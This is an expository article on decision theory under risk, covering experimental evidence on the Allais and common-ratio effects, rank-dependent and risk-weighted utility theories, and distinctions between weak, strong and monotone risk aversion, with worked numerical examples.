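People sometimes choose differently when they face the same options twice, and random errors alone can produce the common-ratio pattern. For the square-root agent, the sure $3,000 has about 4.2 more units of expected utility than the 80% chance of $4,000, but the safer option's advantage falls to about 1.0 when the chances are scaled down. If the agent makes a normally distributed error in each comparison, with a standard deviation of 5 units, it takes the sure amount 80% of the time but the safer of the two long shots only 58% of the time. About 33% of its pairs of choices then show the common-ratio pattern and about 12% show the reverse, although its utility function never changes.

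McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* by asking for valuations instead of choices. A participant might state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the amount that, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser gives the same answer to both questions ($2,560 for the square-root agent), whereas someone with a real common-ratio preference gives a higher answer to the second. If errors are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it, they shouldn't make either answer systematically higher than the other. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference.

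Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations can be biased too. If u is concave, an error that raises utility adds more dollars to a valuation than an equal error that lowers utility subtracts, so errors can shift the average. They propose a stricter test of choices, which counts a violation only if a majority takes the sure amount in one choice and a majority takes the riskier long shot in the other. The noisy square-root agent doesn't fail this test, because its 58% is still above one half. Of the 143 common-ratio designs, 41% show the standard effect on this test and 7% show the reverse.

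In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid partly attribute this to the choice of prizes and probabilities. They simulated an agent that follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility. The agent switched in the common-ratio direction for only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. In most of the others, one option was so much better that the agent preferred it both times.

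The majority test has a weakness of its own, since it treats a group as having a single preference. Suppose 55% of a group mildly prefer the safer options and 45% strongly prefer the riskier ones. Errors mainly affect those with the mild preference, who might take the sure amount 95% of the time but the safer long shot only 66% of the time. Across the whole group, 52% of choices would be for the sure amount and 36% for the safer long shot, so the majority would switch even though everyone maximises expected utility apart from these errors.

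This explanation can't account for the full gap between Kahneman and Tversky's figures, at least if errors are equally large in both problems. Only 35% of their participants took the safer long shot. Anyone who prefers it should take it at least half the time, so at most 70% can have preferred it. Between the two problems, errors could lower the share of safe choices among these people from 100% to 50% at most, and couldn't lower it among anyone else. The overall share could therefore fall by at most 35 percentage points, but it fell by 45.

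In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich 198 choices each, showing every pair of options 11 times, and paid them for one choice picked at random. They also timed each choice, because people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Their method infers that a student prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the student chose x within that limit at least as often as y. This inference is valid for any utility function and requires only very weak assumptions about errors. The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and many of these preferences showed the common-ratio or Allais pattern. This is good evidence that noise doesn't fully explain these patterns, although the students faced only a few versions of each problem.

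McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader experiment in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, asking 2,102 online participants for valuations based on 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both of Allais's effects near the classic numbers. Across much of the rest of the range, they found a modest common-ratio effect but a strong reversal of the pattern in Allais's first problem.

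They also found that people like mixtures. One problem offers $27 for sure or a 90% chance of $35. A third option, a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35, is the same as getting the sure $27 with probability 0.9 and the gamble with probability 0.1. Under the independence axiom, this mixture can't be better than both of its parts, but on average participants' valuations implied that such mixtures were. People differed a good deal, and even the most common combination of the three effects accounted for only 15% of observations. So independence seems to fail, but not always in the direction Allais's examples suggest.

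### Redescribing the outcomes

Some defenders of expected utility theory accept that people choose A and D, but deny that this violates independence. The philosophers Paul Weirich and John Broome suggested that the table of prizes may leave out something that matters. A person who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after giving up a sure million, and may feel bitterly disappointed. That would make this outcome worse than getting nothing from D.

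Let d be the loss of utility from the disappointment. The comparison between A and B is now between

0.01·[u(1m) − u(0) + d] and 0.10·[u(5m) − u(1m)],

while the comparison between C and D stays as it was. An expected utility maximiser can therefore choose A and D, provided that

u(1m) − u(0) < 10·[u(5m) − u(1m)] < u(1m) − u(0) + d.

The amount of disappointment required, d, depends on u. If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, d only has to exceed 0.1, a ninth of the utility of the million. For the penniless agent with square-root utility, d would have to exceed about 11,361, more than eleven times the utility of the million.

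The defence also requires the disappointment to be greater after B than after D. A person who chooses D and learns that ticket 1 came up knows that C would have paid a million. If that is just as disappointing, d appears in both comparisons and the choices are inconsistent again. Still, many people would probably blame themselves more for turning down a certain million than for turning down an 11% chance of one.

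A more serious worry is that, without limits, redescription can make any choices consistent, so that expected utility theory rules out nothing. If getting nothing counts as a different outcome whenever the rejected option was different, then no two choices share any outcomes, and independence never applies. Redescription can also remove violations of transitivity. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome imagines a man called Maurice who prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, but the circle disappears if staying at home instead of going to Rome counts as a different outcome from staying at home instead of climbing.

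Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind the disappointment, the two ways of getting nothing are different outcomes, and choosing A and D is consistent. If the difference is trivial, they are the same outcome, and the choices violate independence.

This gives the theory some content again, but we then have to decide which differences it is rational to care about before we can tell whether anyone has violated an axiom. Philosophers who follow David Hume in holding that reason sets no limits on what people want can't accept such a rule. Broome thinks this counts against their view of reason.

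The defence fits some people who choose A and D better than it fits others. A person might know that losing on ticket 1 would not bother them, and still choose A to be sure of getting something. They have no disappointment to add to the outcome, and they care about how the chances are spread over the prizes.

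## How can an attitude to risk be described separately from utility?

Two people may both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100, but for different reasons. In an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Buchak calls Alice's reason local, because it concerns what particular amounts of money are worth to her, and Bob's global, because it concerns the lottery as a whole.

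An expected utility maximiser can have only local reasons, because an outcome contributes the same amount to expected utility whatever the lottery's other outcomes are. An agent with global risk sensitivity also cares about the lottery's minimum, its maximum, or how far apart its outcomes are. "Local" and "global" don't refer to the size of the stakes, so Bob could have the same reason for refusing to gamble with his pocket money as with his house.

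Buchak thinks that every agent must take a view on these features. Knowing how much you want each outcome and how likely it is doesn't settle whether to make sure of something fairly good or take a chance on something much better. Two people could value every sum of money alike, agree about every probability, and still disagree about this. Under expected utility theory, both should choose whatever is best on average.

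### Weighting each improvement

The simplest way to make an agent cautious without curving its utility function would be to replace each probability p with a smaller weight, such as p², but this can make a gamble worth less than its worst outcome. An even chance of $1,000 or $1,100, for example, would be worth ¼ × $1,000 + ¼ × $1,100 = $525.

The economist John Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, avoided this problem by transforming a different probability, the probability of getting at least a given outcome. To see how this works, we can first write expected utility in an unfamiliar way. Put the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The agent is sure of at least u(x₁). It has some probability of getting x₂ or better, which would improve on the worst outcome by at least u(x₂) − u(x₁), and so on up the list:

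EU = u(x₁) + P(x₂ or better)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + P(xₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Rank-dependent utility applies a risk function r to each of these probabilities:

RDU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better))·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ))·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. Buchak gives the example of a lottery that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The agent is sure to get at least $1, and has a probability of ½ of getting at least $1 more and a probability of ¼ of getting another $2 on top of that. If the agent's utility is linear in money, the lottery is worth 1 + r(½) × 1 + r(¼) × 2 dollars.

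| Risk function | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | $1.38 |
| r(p) = p | $2.00 |
| r(p) = √p | $2.71 |

The middle row is expected utility, the special case r(p) = p. With p², every possible improvement over the worst outcome counts for less than its probability, so the agent is cautious. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* gives √p as an example for someone who likes risk. An agent that considered only the worst outcome would have r(p) = 0 for every p below 1.

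One can also calculate the value by giving each outcome its own weight, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. The weight is r(probability of that outcome or better) minus r(probability of a better outcome). With r(p) = p², the weights on $1, $2 and $4 are ¾, 3/16 and 1/16. They add up to 1, so the value always lies between the worst and best outcomes. Since r is increasing, each weight is positive, and improving any outcome makes the lottery better. The outcomes $2 and $4 are equally likely, but $2 has three times the weight because it ranks lower.

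### The rank-weighting agent

A second imagined agent, the rank-weighting agent, values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². It values the even chance of $0 or $100 at (½)² × $100 = $25. The square-root agent also values this chance at $25 when it owns nothing.

The two agents also agree on the value of any lottery that pays x dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing. The rank-weighting agent values it at p²x dollars. The square-root agent's expected utility is p√x, which is the utility it gets from a sure p²x dollars. Choices between lotteries of this form, or between one of them and a sure amount, therefore cannot distinguish the two agents.

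Both agents therefore take the safer option twice in the common-ratio problem, choosing $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, and a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000. Whether a separate risk attitude produces the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found depends on the risk function. With linear utility and r(p) = p/(2 − p), the 80% chance is worth about $2,667, less than the sure $3,000, but the 20% chance is worth about $444, more than the $429 for the 25% chance.

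The two agents differ when a lottery has more than one outcome above zero. Suppose we add $1,000 to both sides of the toss, so that it pays $1,000 or $1,100. The rank-weighting agent values this at 1,000 + ¼ × 100 = $1,025, and the square-root agent at about $1,049. The first agent's risk premium is still $25, but the second's has dropped from $25 to about 60 cents. The square-root agent was cautious because its first few dollars matter so much to it, and these are no longer at stake. The rank-weighting agent responds to the gap between the outcomes, which hasn't changed.

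If we double every outcome instead, the rank-weighting agent's premium doubles. The agent therefore has both constant absolute and constant relative risk aversion. An expected utility maximiser can have both only if it is risk-neutral, because A(w) and w · A(w) can't both be constant unless A(w) is zero.

With the function p², the rank-weighting agent values a lottery at the expected value of the worse of two independent draws, although it knows there will be only one draw. The worse draw reaches a given amount only if both draws do, and if one draw does so with probability p, both do so with probability p². For the lottery with $1,000 and $1,100, both draws give $1,100 a quarter of the time, and otherwise the worse one is $1,000.

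The worse of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. It follows that

value = expected value − ½ × (expected gap between two independent draws).

The agent's risk premium directly measures how spread out the lottery is. In the toss for $100, two independent draws differ by $100 half of the time, so the expected gap is $50 and the premium is half of that, $25.

The square-root agent's certainty equivalent has a similar form. It is the square of the expected value of √x, which equals the expected value of √(xy) for two independent draws x and y. The geometric mean √(xy) is never less than the smaller of x and y, so the square-root agent never values a lottery less than the rank-weighting agent does. *Risk attitudes in axiomatic decision theory* (Baccelli, 2017) defines one agent as more risk averse than another if the first agent's certainty equivalent is never higher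 than the second's. By this definition, the rank-weighting agent is more risk averse than the square-root agent, even though its utility function is linear.

It can also make Allais's choices, which no utility function allows on its own. Take the four options in his first problem, but reduce the top prize from $5 million to $2.5 million. In millions of dollars, the agent's values are:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
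|---|---|---|
| A: $1m for sure | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of $1m, 10% chance of $2.5m | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.5 | 0.9951 |
| C: 11% chance of $1m | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $2.5m | 0.10² × 2.5 | 0.025 |

The agent chooses A and D. Raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight on the first million, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Buchak shows that an agent can make these choices only if r(0.11) − r(0.10) is less than 1 − r(0.99). Meeting this condition isn't enough, because with the original top prize of $5 million the same agent values B at 1.0201 and A at 1, and so chooses B and D. It chooses A and D only if the top prize is between $1.21 million and $2.99 million.

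### A different curve for every lottery

Mark Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes expected utility theory as a former success story of economics, with solid axioms and useful results about risk aversion. In 1982, he showed that many of these results survive without the independence axiom, provided that the value V of a lottery changes smoothly when the lottery does. A smooth curve looks almost straight from close up. In the same way, an agent with smooth preferences ranks small changes to a lottery L almost as if it were maximising expected utility:

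V(L′) − V(L) ≈ the sum over outcomes x of [p′(x) − p(x)]·u(x; L),

where p(x) and p′(x) are the probabilities of x in L and in the slightly different lottery L′. Machina called u(x; L) the local utility function at L. It is local to a lottery, which is a different idea from Buchak's local reasons. In expected utility theory, every lottery has the same utility function, whereas in Machina's theory it can change from one lottery to another.

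To explain Allais's choices, Machina proposed that an agent's local utility function becomes more risk averse as the lottery improves. The agent is therefore cautious when comparing A and B, which almost always pay at least a million, and bolder when comparing C and D, which usually pay nothing. A possible defence is that a bad result is harder to accept when you stood to do well. The proposal can't explain why some experiments on Allais's problem produced mostly B and C. Machina's general theory can accommodate these results, but only because it allows the local utility function to change in almost any way.

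Even the rank-weighting agent has something like a local utility function. Suppose we give a new outcome x a tiny probability and reduce the other probabilities in proportion. Two draws are very unlikely to both be x, so the change matters mainly when one draw is x and the other comes from the original lottery. The agent keeps the smaller of the two, and its local utility for x is the average of that smaller amount, up to the choice of unit. If the original lottery is the toss for $100, this average is x/2 for x up to $100 and stays at $50 beyond that. If it is the lottery with $1,000 and $1,100, the average rises dollar for dollar with x up to $1,000, half as fast up to $1,100, and then not at all.

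Both curves are concave, but every dollar is worth the same to this agent when no chance is involved. The flat parts don't mean that it has no use for money above the top prize. They mean that a tiny chance of a larger prize adds almost nothing to its value for the lottery. So Machina's method can describe choices that break the independence axiom, but it doesn't separate the two attitudes, since each local curve can again contain both. (The rank-weighting agent also falls outside Machina's own theory, which requires the approximation to hold for small changes in the amounts as well as in the probabilities. It fails because the corners in the agent's curves move with the outcomes.)

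### What does the risk function stand for?

Rank-dependent theories represent the two attitudes with separate functions. Wakker (2001), in *Testing and Characterizing Properties of Nonadditive Measures*, calls the attitude that r describes "chance attitude". Economists and philosophers who use the formula have interpreted it differently.

Quiggin's theory covers lotteries with known probabilities, as in roulette. According to Easwaran, Quiggin meant it to describe how people choose rather than how they ought to. In the theory, r represents how much weight people give to known probabilities, and u can have any shape.

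The economist Menahem Yaari proposed a narrower theory in 1987, in which utility is linear in money, so r has to account for all of an agent's risk aversion. The agent can value a lottery dollar by dollar, weighting each dollar it might pay by r(probability of getting at least that much) and adding up the weights. In the toss for $100, each of the hundred dollars has probability ½, so the rank-weighting agent gives each a weight of ¼ and again values the toss at $25.

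Yaari called this the dual theory because it reverses the roles of payments and probabilities. The ordinary independence axiom concerns mixtures of probabilities, in which a random draw determines which of two lotteries the agent faces. The dual axiom, as the Experimental Economics Center (2006) sets it out, concerns mixtures of payments. Mixing two lotteries this way means matching their outcomes by rank, from worst to best, and averaging the amounts. The axiom requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed in equal proportion with a third.

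For example, the rank-weighting agent finds a sure $25 exactly as good as the toss for $100. Mixing each half and half with an even chance of $0 or $200 turns the sure $25 into an even chance of $12.50 or $112.50, and the toss into an even chance of $0 or $150. The rank-weighting agent values both mixtures at $37.50, so it is still indifferent, as the dual axiom requires. The penniless square-root agent was also indifferent at the start, but it values the first mixture at $50 and the second at $37.50, so it breaks the dual axiom. It obeys the ordinary axiom, which the rank-weighting agent breaks.

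Yaari's theory isolates the attitude to risk by leaving out diminishing marginal utility, so it would misdescribe Hansson's gambler, who turns down the gamble only because further copies of the book are almost worthless to him. In Stefánsson and Bradley's version of the story, he is neutral towards risk, and the full formula can represent him with a concave u and r(p) = p.

Buchak's theory, which she developed at length in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), uses a formula of the same form as Quiggin's, but the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. She offers it as an account of what a rational agent may prefer, though whether rationality permits such preferences is a separate question. On her view, r describes how an agent pursues its aims and is distinct from its beliefs and desires. In particular, it measures how much chance of a better outcome the agent would give up to make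 the worst outcome less bad.

In Buchak's theory, r does not represent a belief that good outcomes are less likely than they are. Buchak rules this out with an axiom under which the agent's probabilities don't depend on which prizes are attached to which events. If the agent thinks one event more likely than another, it always prefers to have the better prize on the more likely event. A pessimist in the ordinary sense would change its mind about how likely the events are whenever the prizes were swapped.

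Her own explanation of r is based on which trade-offs an agent accepts. The table applies a version of her example to the rank-weighting agent. In each row, the agent can choose between two bets on a fair coin.

| First bet | Value | Second bet | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads $10, tails $150 | $45 | Heads $0, tails $180 | $45 |
| Heads $110, tails $150 | $120 | Heads $100, tails $180 | $120 |
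| Heads $10, tails $50 | $20 | Heads $0, tails $80 | $20 |
| Heads $110, tails $50 | $65 | Heads $100, tails $80 | $85 |

In every row, the first bet pays $10 more on heads and $30 less on tails. For an expected utility maximiser, indifference in the first two rows would show that the step from $0 to $10 is worth as much as the step from $100 to $110. If it were also indifferent in the third row, it would have to be indifferent in the fourth. The rank-weighting agent isn't indifferent in the fourth row, because heads is now the better outcome. It will give up $30 from the better outcome to add $10 to the worse one, but not the other way round. Buchak compares this to taking money from the best-off person in a society to help the worst-off, which someone could favour without favouring the reverse. Her theory departs from expected utility because its axioms require consistent trade-offs only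 among bets that put the events in the same order.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, questions another kind of "global" feature of the theory, that an agent has one risk function for every choice, whatever the size of the stakes. Armendt imagines a gamble in which the agent might gain or lose 10 units of utility, about as much as an unexpected $100 is worth to it. In a second gamble, the agent might gain or lose a billion units, and the loss is something like slow death by torture. If the probabilities are the same, Buchak's formula gives the good and bad outcomes the same weights in both gambles. The utility function can't explain greater caution in the second gamble either, because the stakes are already stated in utility.

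He compares this to a law that lets drivers choose how far to depart from the speed limit but makes them depart in the same way on every road. Expected utility theory is stricter, since it requires r(p) = p everywhere. But if people may choose their own attitude to risk, it is harder to see why they should have to take the same attitude to small losses as to terrible ones.

### Risk attitudes as desires about chances

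Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that an attitude to risk isn't an attitude to concrete outcomes such as sums of money, but they think it is still a desire, one about how chances are distributed. They build on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent attaches degrees of desirability to propositions, and add propositions about chances, such as "the chance of getting $100 is ½". An agent can then find a half chance of $100 more or less than half as desirable as $100 itself.

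R(x) is the desirability of a chance x of $100, on a scale where $100 has desirability 1 and nothing has desirability 0. Expected utility theory requires R to be a straight line. An agent that values money linearly but makes the rank-weighting agent's choices has R(x) = x², so each further percentage point of chance adds more desirability than the one before. R plays the same role as a risk function, but it comes from the agent's desires and can differ from one good to another. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a professional gambler who cares only about expected winnings in the casino but is extremely careful with his health. Buchak's theory has a single r, so it has to explain this difference through his utilities.

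Stefánsson and Bradley's main objection to a free-standing risk function starts from Buchak's own view that we try to make our beliefs fit the world, and try to make the world fit our desires. Bob prefers a sure $5 to a bet that pays $5 on average. If he is rational, he will turn down such bets and hedge the ones he already has, so that he ends up with something decent however things turn out. They conclude that he is trying to make the world fit his attitude to risk, which makes that attitude a desire by Buchak's test.

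Buchak could reply that Bob's caution concerns how he pursues what he wants, and isn't a further thing he wants. Every agent needs some way of getting from beliefs and desires to choices. Expected utility maximisers also turn down some bets and accept others, but we don't normally say they have a special desire for chances to be averaged. This wouldn't trouble Stefánsson and Bradley, who think that people who are neutral towards risk also want chances distributed in a certain way. The disagreement may now look merely verbal.

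However, it affects what we must say about Bob after the coin has landed. In earlier work, Stefánsson and Bradley connected the straight-line R of expected utility theory to what they call chance neutrality. An agent is chance neutral if, once it knows which outcome occurred, it no longer cares how likely that outcome was. An agent with a curved R must violate this condition for some outcome. So in their theory, Bob still cares about the chances after he has won or lost. They consider this perfectly rational, and some people may well feel this way. But Bob could instead care only about money and be cautious only while deciding how to get it, which Buchak's theory describes more naturally.

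The two theories also make different predictions about bets with unknown chances. Suppose you can win $10 if a coin lands heads. One coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. If you are equally confident of winning with either coin, Buchak's formula gives both bets the same value. Most people would rather bet on the fair coin, a preference known as ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson and Bradley's theory can explain this preference, because the fair coin is certain to give you a half chance of winning, while the other coin gives you a chance of either 0 or 1. If each equal increase in the chance of winning is less desirable than the one before, a half chance is more desirable than the two extremes are on average.

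This explanation awkwardly implies that Bob would strongly prefer the coin he knows less about. If R(x) = x², a half chance of the prize has a desirability of ¼, but the coin with two identical sides has an average desirability of ½, since its chance of winning is either 0 or 1. The same holds for anyone who values money linearly and would rather have half of a prize for sure than a half chance of all of it. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this result for the typical person by supposing that the desirability of both money and chances increases ever more slowly. Half of the prize for sure might then have a desirability of 0.7 and a half chance of the whole prize 0.6. That person prefers the sure amount to the fair coin, and the fair coin to the coin with two identical sides. But they prefer the sure amount only because extra money is worth less and less to them, which is Alice's reason and not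 Bob's.

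## Is disliking any gamble the same as disliking a wider spread?

The square-root agent and the rank-weighting agent both consider receiving a lottery's expected value for certain at least as good as playing the lottery. Economists call this weak risk aversion. An agent is strongly risk averse if it never prefers a mean-preserving spread of a lottery to the lottery itself. Strong risk aversion implies weak, because every lottery is a mean-preserving spread of its own expected value. The converse is less obvious, because weak risk aversion concerns only choices in which one option is certain. An investor choosing between two portfolios of shares, for example, has no certain option.

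### When is one lottery riskier than another?

In 1970, the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz gave what is now the standard answer. If X and Y have the same expected value, the following three statements are equivalent:

- A series of mean-preserving spreads leads from X to Y.
- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever X pays.
- Every expected utility maximiser with a concave utility function finds X at least as good as Y.

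Rothschild and Stiglitz explain the noise by treating X as a lottery ticket. Y is the same ticket with some prizes replaced by further lottery tickets, each with the same expected value as the prize it replaces. By Jensen's inequality, an agent with a concave u never gains from such a replacement, so the second statement implies the third. It is hard to prove that if no such agent prefers Y to X, a series of spreads leads from X to Y. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a simple way to construct the series.

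De Giorgi and Mahmoud define spreads by an integral condition that amounts to comparing average shortfalls. A lottery's average shortfall is how far its results fall below a given target on average, counting any result above the target as no shortfall. Y is a spread of X if the two have the same expected value and Y's average shortfall is at least as large as X's for every target.

Variance can't replace this test. A mean-preserving spread never lowers the variance, but a lottery can have a higher variance than another without being a spread of it. Suppose lottery A pays $50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while lottery B pays $30 with probability 0.9 and otherwise $130. Both have an expected value of $40, but A's variance is 400 and B's is 900. A has the larger average shortfall for a target of $30 ($6 against $0) but the smaller one for a target of $50 ($10 against $18), so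 neither lottery is a spread of the other, and risk-averse agents can disagree about them. The square-root agent, if it has no other wealth, values A at $32 and B at about $36.84, so it prefers B despite the higher variance. The rank-weighting agent prefers A, which it values at $32, to B, which it values at $31.

### Why the two notions coincide under expected utility

Suppose a weakly risk-averse agent faces a lottery in which one prize is $10, and that prize is replaced with a coin toss for $0 or $20. The agent considers the toss no better than $10 on its own, so by the independence axiom, the agent considers the new lottery no better than the original. Every mean-preserving spread consists of replacements like this one, so the agent is also strongly risk averse. In expected utility theory, weak and strong risk aversion are each equivalent to a concave u.

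An agent that violates the independence axiom may dislike the toss on its own but like it as part of a larger lottery. This can happen even if the agent values every dollar equally and all its caution comes from its risk function r.

With linear utility, weak risk aversion requires only that r(p) ≤ p for every p. If r(p) were greater than p for some p, the agent would value a chance p of $100 at more than its expected value. If r(p) is never greater than p, the agent weights each improvement over the worst outcome by at most its probability, and so values no lottery at more than its expected value.

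Strong risk aversion requires r to be convex, which means it rises more steeply at higher probabilities. Suppose a spread takes some probability from a middle outcome and moves half of it up and half of it down by the same amount. The agent then has a higher chance of the top outcome but a lower chance of at least the middle one. These chances change by the same amount, but the second starts from a higher probability, so the loss outweighs the gain if r is steeper at higher probabilities.

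The kinked agent has linear utility, and its r is made up of straight lines joining r(0) = 0, r(0.25) = 0.1, r(0.5) = 0.4, r(0.75) = 0.5 and r(1) = 1. Its r(p) never exceeds p, but r rises by 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 over the four quarters, so it isn't convex. The table shows the certainty equivalents of three options with an expected value of $10 each, for agents with no other wealth.

| Agent | $10 for sure | $0, $10 or $20 with chances ¼, ½, ¼ | $0 or $20 with equal chances |
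|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root agent | $10 | $7.29 | $5 |
| Rank-weighting agent | $10 | $6.25 | $5 |
| Kinked agent | $10 | $6 | $8 |

For the kinked agent, moving from the middle option to the last raises the chance of $20 from ¼ to ½, which adds 0.3 × $10 = $3. It also lowers the chance of at least $10 from ¾ to ½, which subtracts only 0.1 × $10 = $1. The agent always accepts a lottery's expected value in place of the lottery, but if it has to take a risk, it sometimes prefers the wider spread. A person might reason similarly if they wanted safety above all but, when they couldn't have it, cared mostly about a good chance of the top prize.

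### Spreads that never cushion

Some people may find strong risk aversion too demanding, and in 1992 Quiggin proposed monotone risk aversion, which lies between weak and strong risk aversion. An agent is monotone risk averse if it never prefers a monotone spread of a lottery to the lottery itself. A monotone spread adds noise that never falls as the original lottery's payoff rises, so the noise can't offset a bad result. When the results are ranked from worst to best, the gap between any two stays the same or grows.

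Baccelli compares two ways of spreading an even chance of $5 or $15. An even chance of $0 or $20 is a monotone spread, since the two results move further apart. A ¾ chance of $5 and a ¼ chance of $25 is a mean-preserving spread but not a monotone one, because half of the original chance of $15 becomes a chance of $5, the same as the lower result.

With linear utility, a weakly risk-averse agent is also monotone risk averse. When the possible results rank in the same order under a lottery and under the added noise, the agent values the two together at the sum of their separate values. The noise has an expected value of zero, so the agent values it at zero or less. The kinked agent therefore dislikes every monotone spread. The spread it likes in the table isn't monotone, because some results that were $10 above the worst are now equal to it.

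### When both functions curve

In the full rank-dependent theory, both u and r can curve. Chew, Karni and Safra proved in 1987 that an agent in this theory is strongly risk averse if and only if u is concave and r is convex. So even extreme curvature in one function can't make up for the wrong curvature in the other.

Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2018), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, derive an approximation that helps to explain why. Suppose a lottery pays w with probability 2e, and otherwise w − d or w + d. A spread then moves half of the probability on w to each side. Let λ be the amount by which the middle outcome w would have to fall for the agent to find the original lottery no better than the spread. If q is the probability of w + d after the spread, then for small d and e

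λ ≈ ½ · d² · A(w) + ½ · d · e · r″(q)/r′(q).

Here A(w) is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion of u. An agent that dislikes every spread can't have a negative A(w), because the first term dominates when e is very small compared with d. Its r″ can't be negative either, because the second term dominates when d is very small compared with e.

The first term comes from the variance of the noise. The second comes from its maxiance, Eeckhoudt and Laeven's name for the expected value of the better of two independent draws minus the expected value of one. For the rank-weighting agent, a lottery's risk premium is exactly its maxiance.

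Weak risk aversion requires less. In 1994, Chateauneuf and Cohen showed that if u is concave and differentiable, a rank-dependent agent is weakly risk averse exactly when r(p) ≤ p for every p. Their more general conditions also allow weak risk aversion with a convex u, where each extra dollar adds more utility than the one before.

For example, take u(x) = x² and r(p) = p², for nonnegative amounts. The agent's utility for a lottery is then the expected square of the smaller of two independent draws from it. That square is never more than the product of the two draws, and the expected product of two independent draws is the square of the lottery's expected value. So the agent never prefers a lottery to getting its expected value for sure. But the agent values the middle option in the table at $8.66 and the wider one at $10, so it isn't strongly risk averse.

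This agent isn't monotone risk averse either, because it values an even chance of $10 or $50 at about $26.46 but the monotone spread to $0 or $60 at $30. Conversely, an agent with u(x) = √x and r(p) = √p has diminishing marginal utility but never prefers a lottery's expected value for sure to the lottery itself. So outside expected utility theory, the curvature of u alone doesn't determine whether an agent avoids risk, even in the weak sense.

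### Full and partial insurance

Weak risk aversion is defined by comparing a lottery with its expected value, but one might ask why not with, say, its median. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2025) instead uses insurance to define both the dislike of any gamble and the dislike of a wider spread. It describes a grape grower whose crop fails in heavy rain and a rice farmer whose crop fails in drought. If heavy rain and drought are equally likely, a contract that pays out after rain has the same distribution of payments as one that pays out after drought. Even if both contracts have the same price, the rain contract removes the grape grower's risk, while the drought contract adds to it.

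Maccheroni and colleagues prove that an agent is weakly risk averse exactly when it always prefers full insurance to any equally priced contract with the same distribution of payments. This holds for any transitive preferences that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose someone is equally likely to lose $10, $20 or nothing. Full insurance pays $10, $20 and nothing in these three cases. Another contract pays nothing, $10 and $20, which leaves its owner $10 down, $10 down or $20 up. Apart from the price, which is the same for both contracts, the choice is between no change and a gamble with an expected value of zero. They also show that every gamble with an expected value of zero can arise in this way.

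Most insurance is partial. It may cover a fixed share of the loss, or the part above a deductible and up to a limit. For continuous preferences, strong risk aversion is equivalent to always preferring partial insurance of either kind to an equally priced contract with the same distribution of payments.

The kinked agent fails this test. Suppose it owns $30 and is equally likely to lose nothing, $10, $20 or $30. It can buy a policy for $10 with a $10 deductible and a $10 limit, which pays $10 if the agent loses $20 or $30. The agent then ends up with $0, $10 or $20, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. A second contract, also for $10, pays $10 if the agent loses $10 or $30, and leaves it with an even chance of $0 or $20. The kinked agent prefers the second contract, even though that contract doesn't cover the $20 loss.

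Maccheroni and colleagues suggest that the popularity of partial insurance may support the view that most policyholders are strongly risk averse. This evidence seems weak, because buyers rarely get to choose between a policy and an equally distributed contract that insures them badly. As they also note, insurers have their own reasons for deductibles, such as the cost of assessing small claims.

### Hedging and pooling

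Risk-averse people are also supposed to diversify. In *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes*, He, Liu and Wang (2026) consider agents that find a mixture of two payoffs with the same distribution at least as good as either payoff alone. They show that what this preference implies about risk attitudes depends on how the two payoffs are related.

Some agents may always accept a hedge only when it is perfect, meaning that one payoff is high exactly when the other is low. This is enough for weak risk aversion. If we average a lottery with its mirror image, the distance between the best and worst results falls by at least half. If we keep repeating this with each new lottery, the results converge on the expected value. The agent accepts every step, so it must find the expected value at least as good as the original lottery. Always accepting perfect hedges is still a weaker requirement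 than strong risk aversion.

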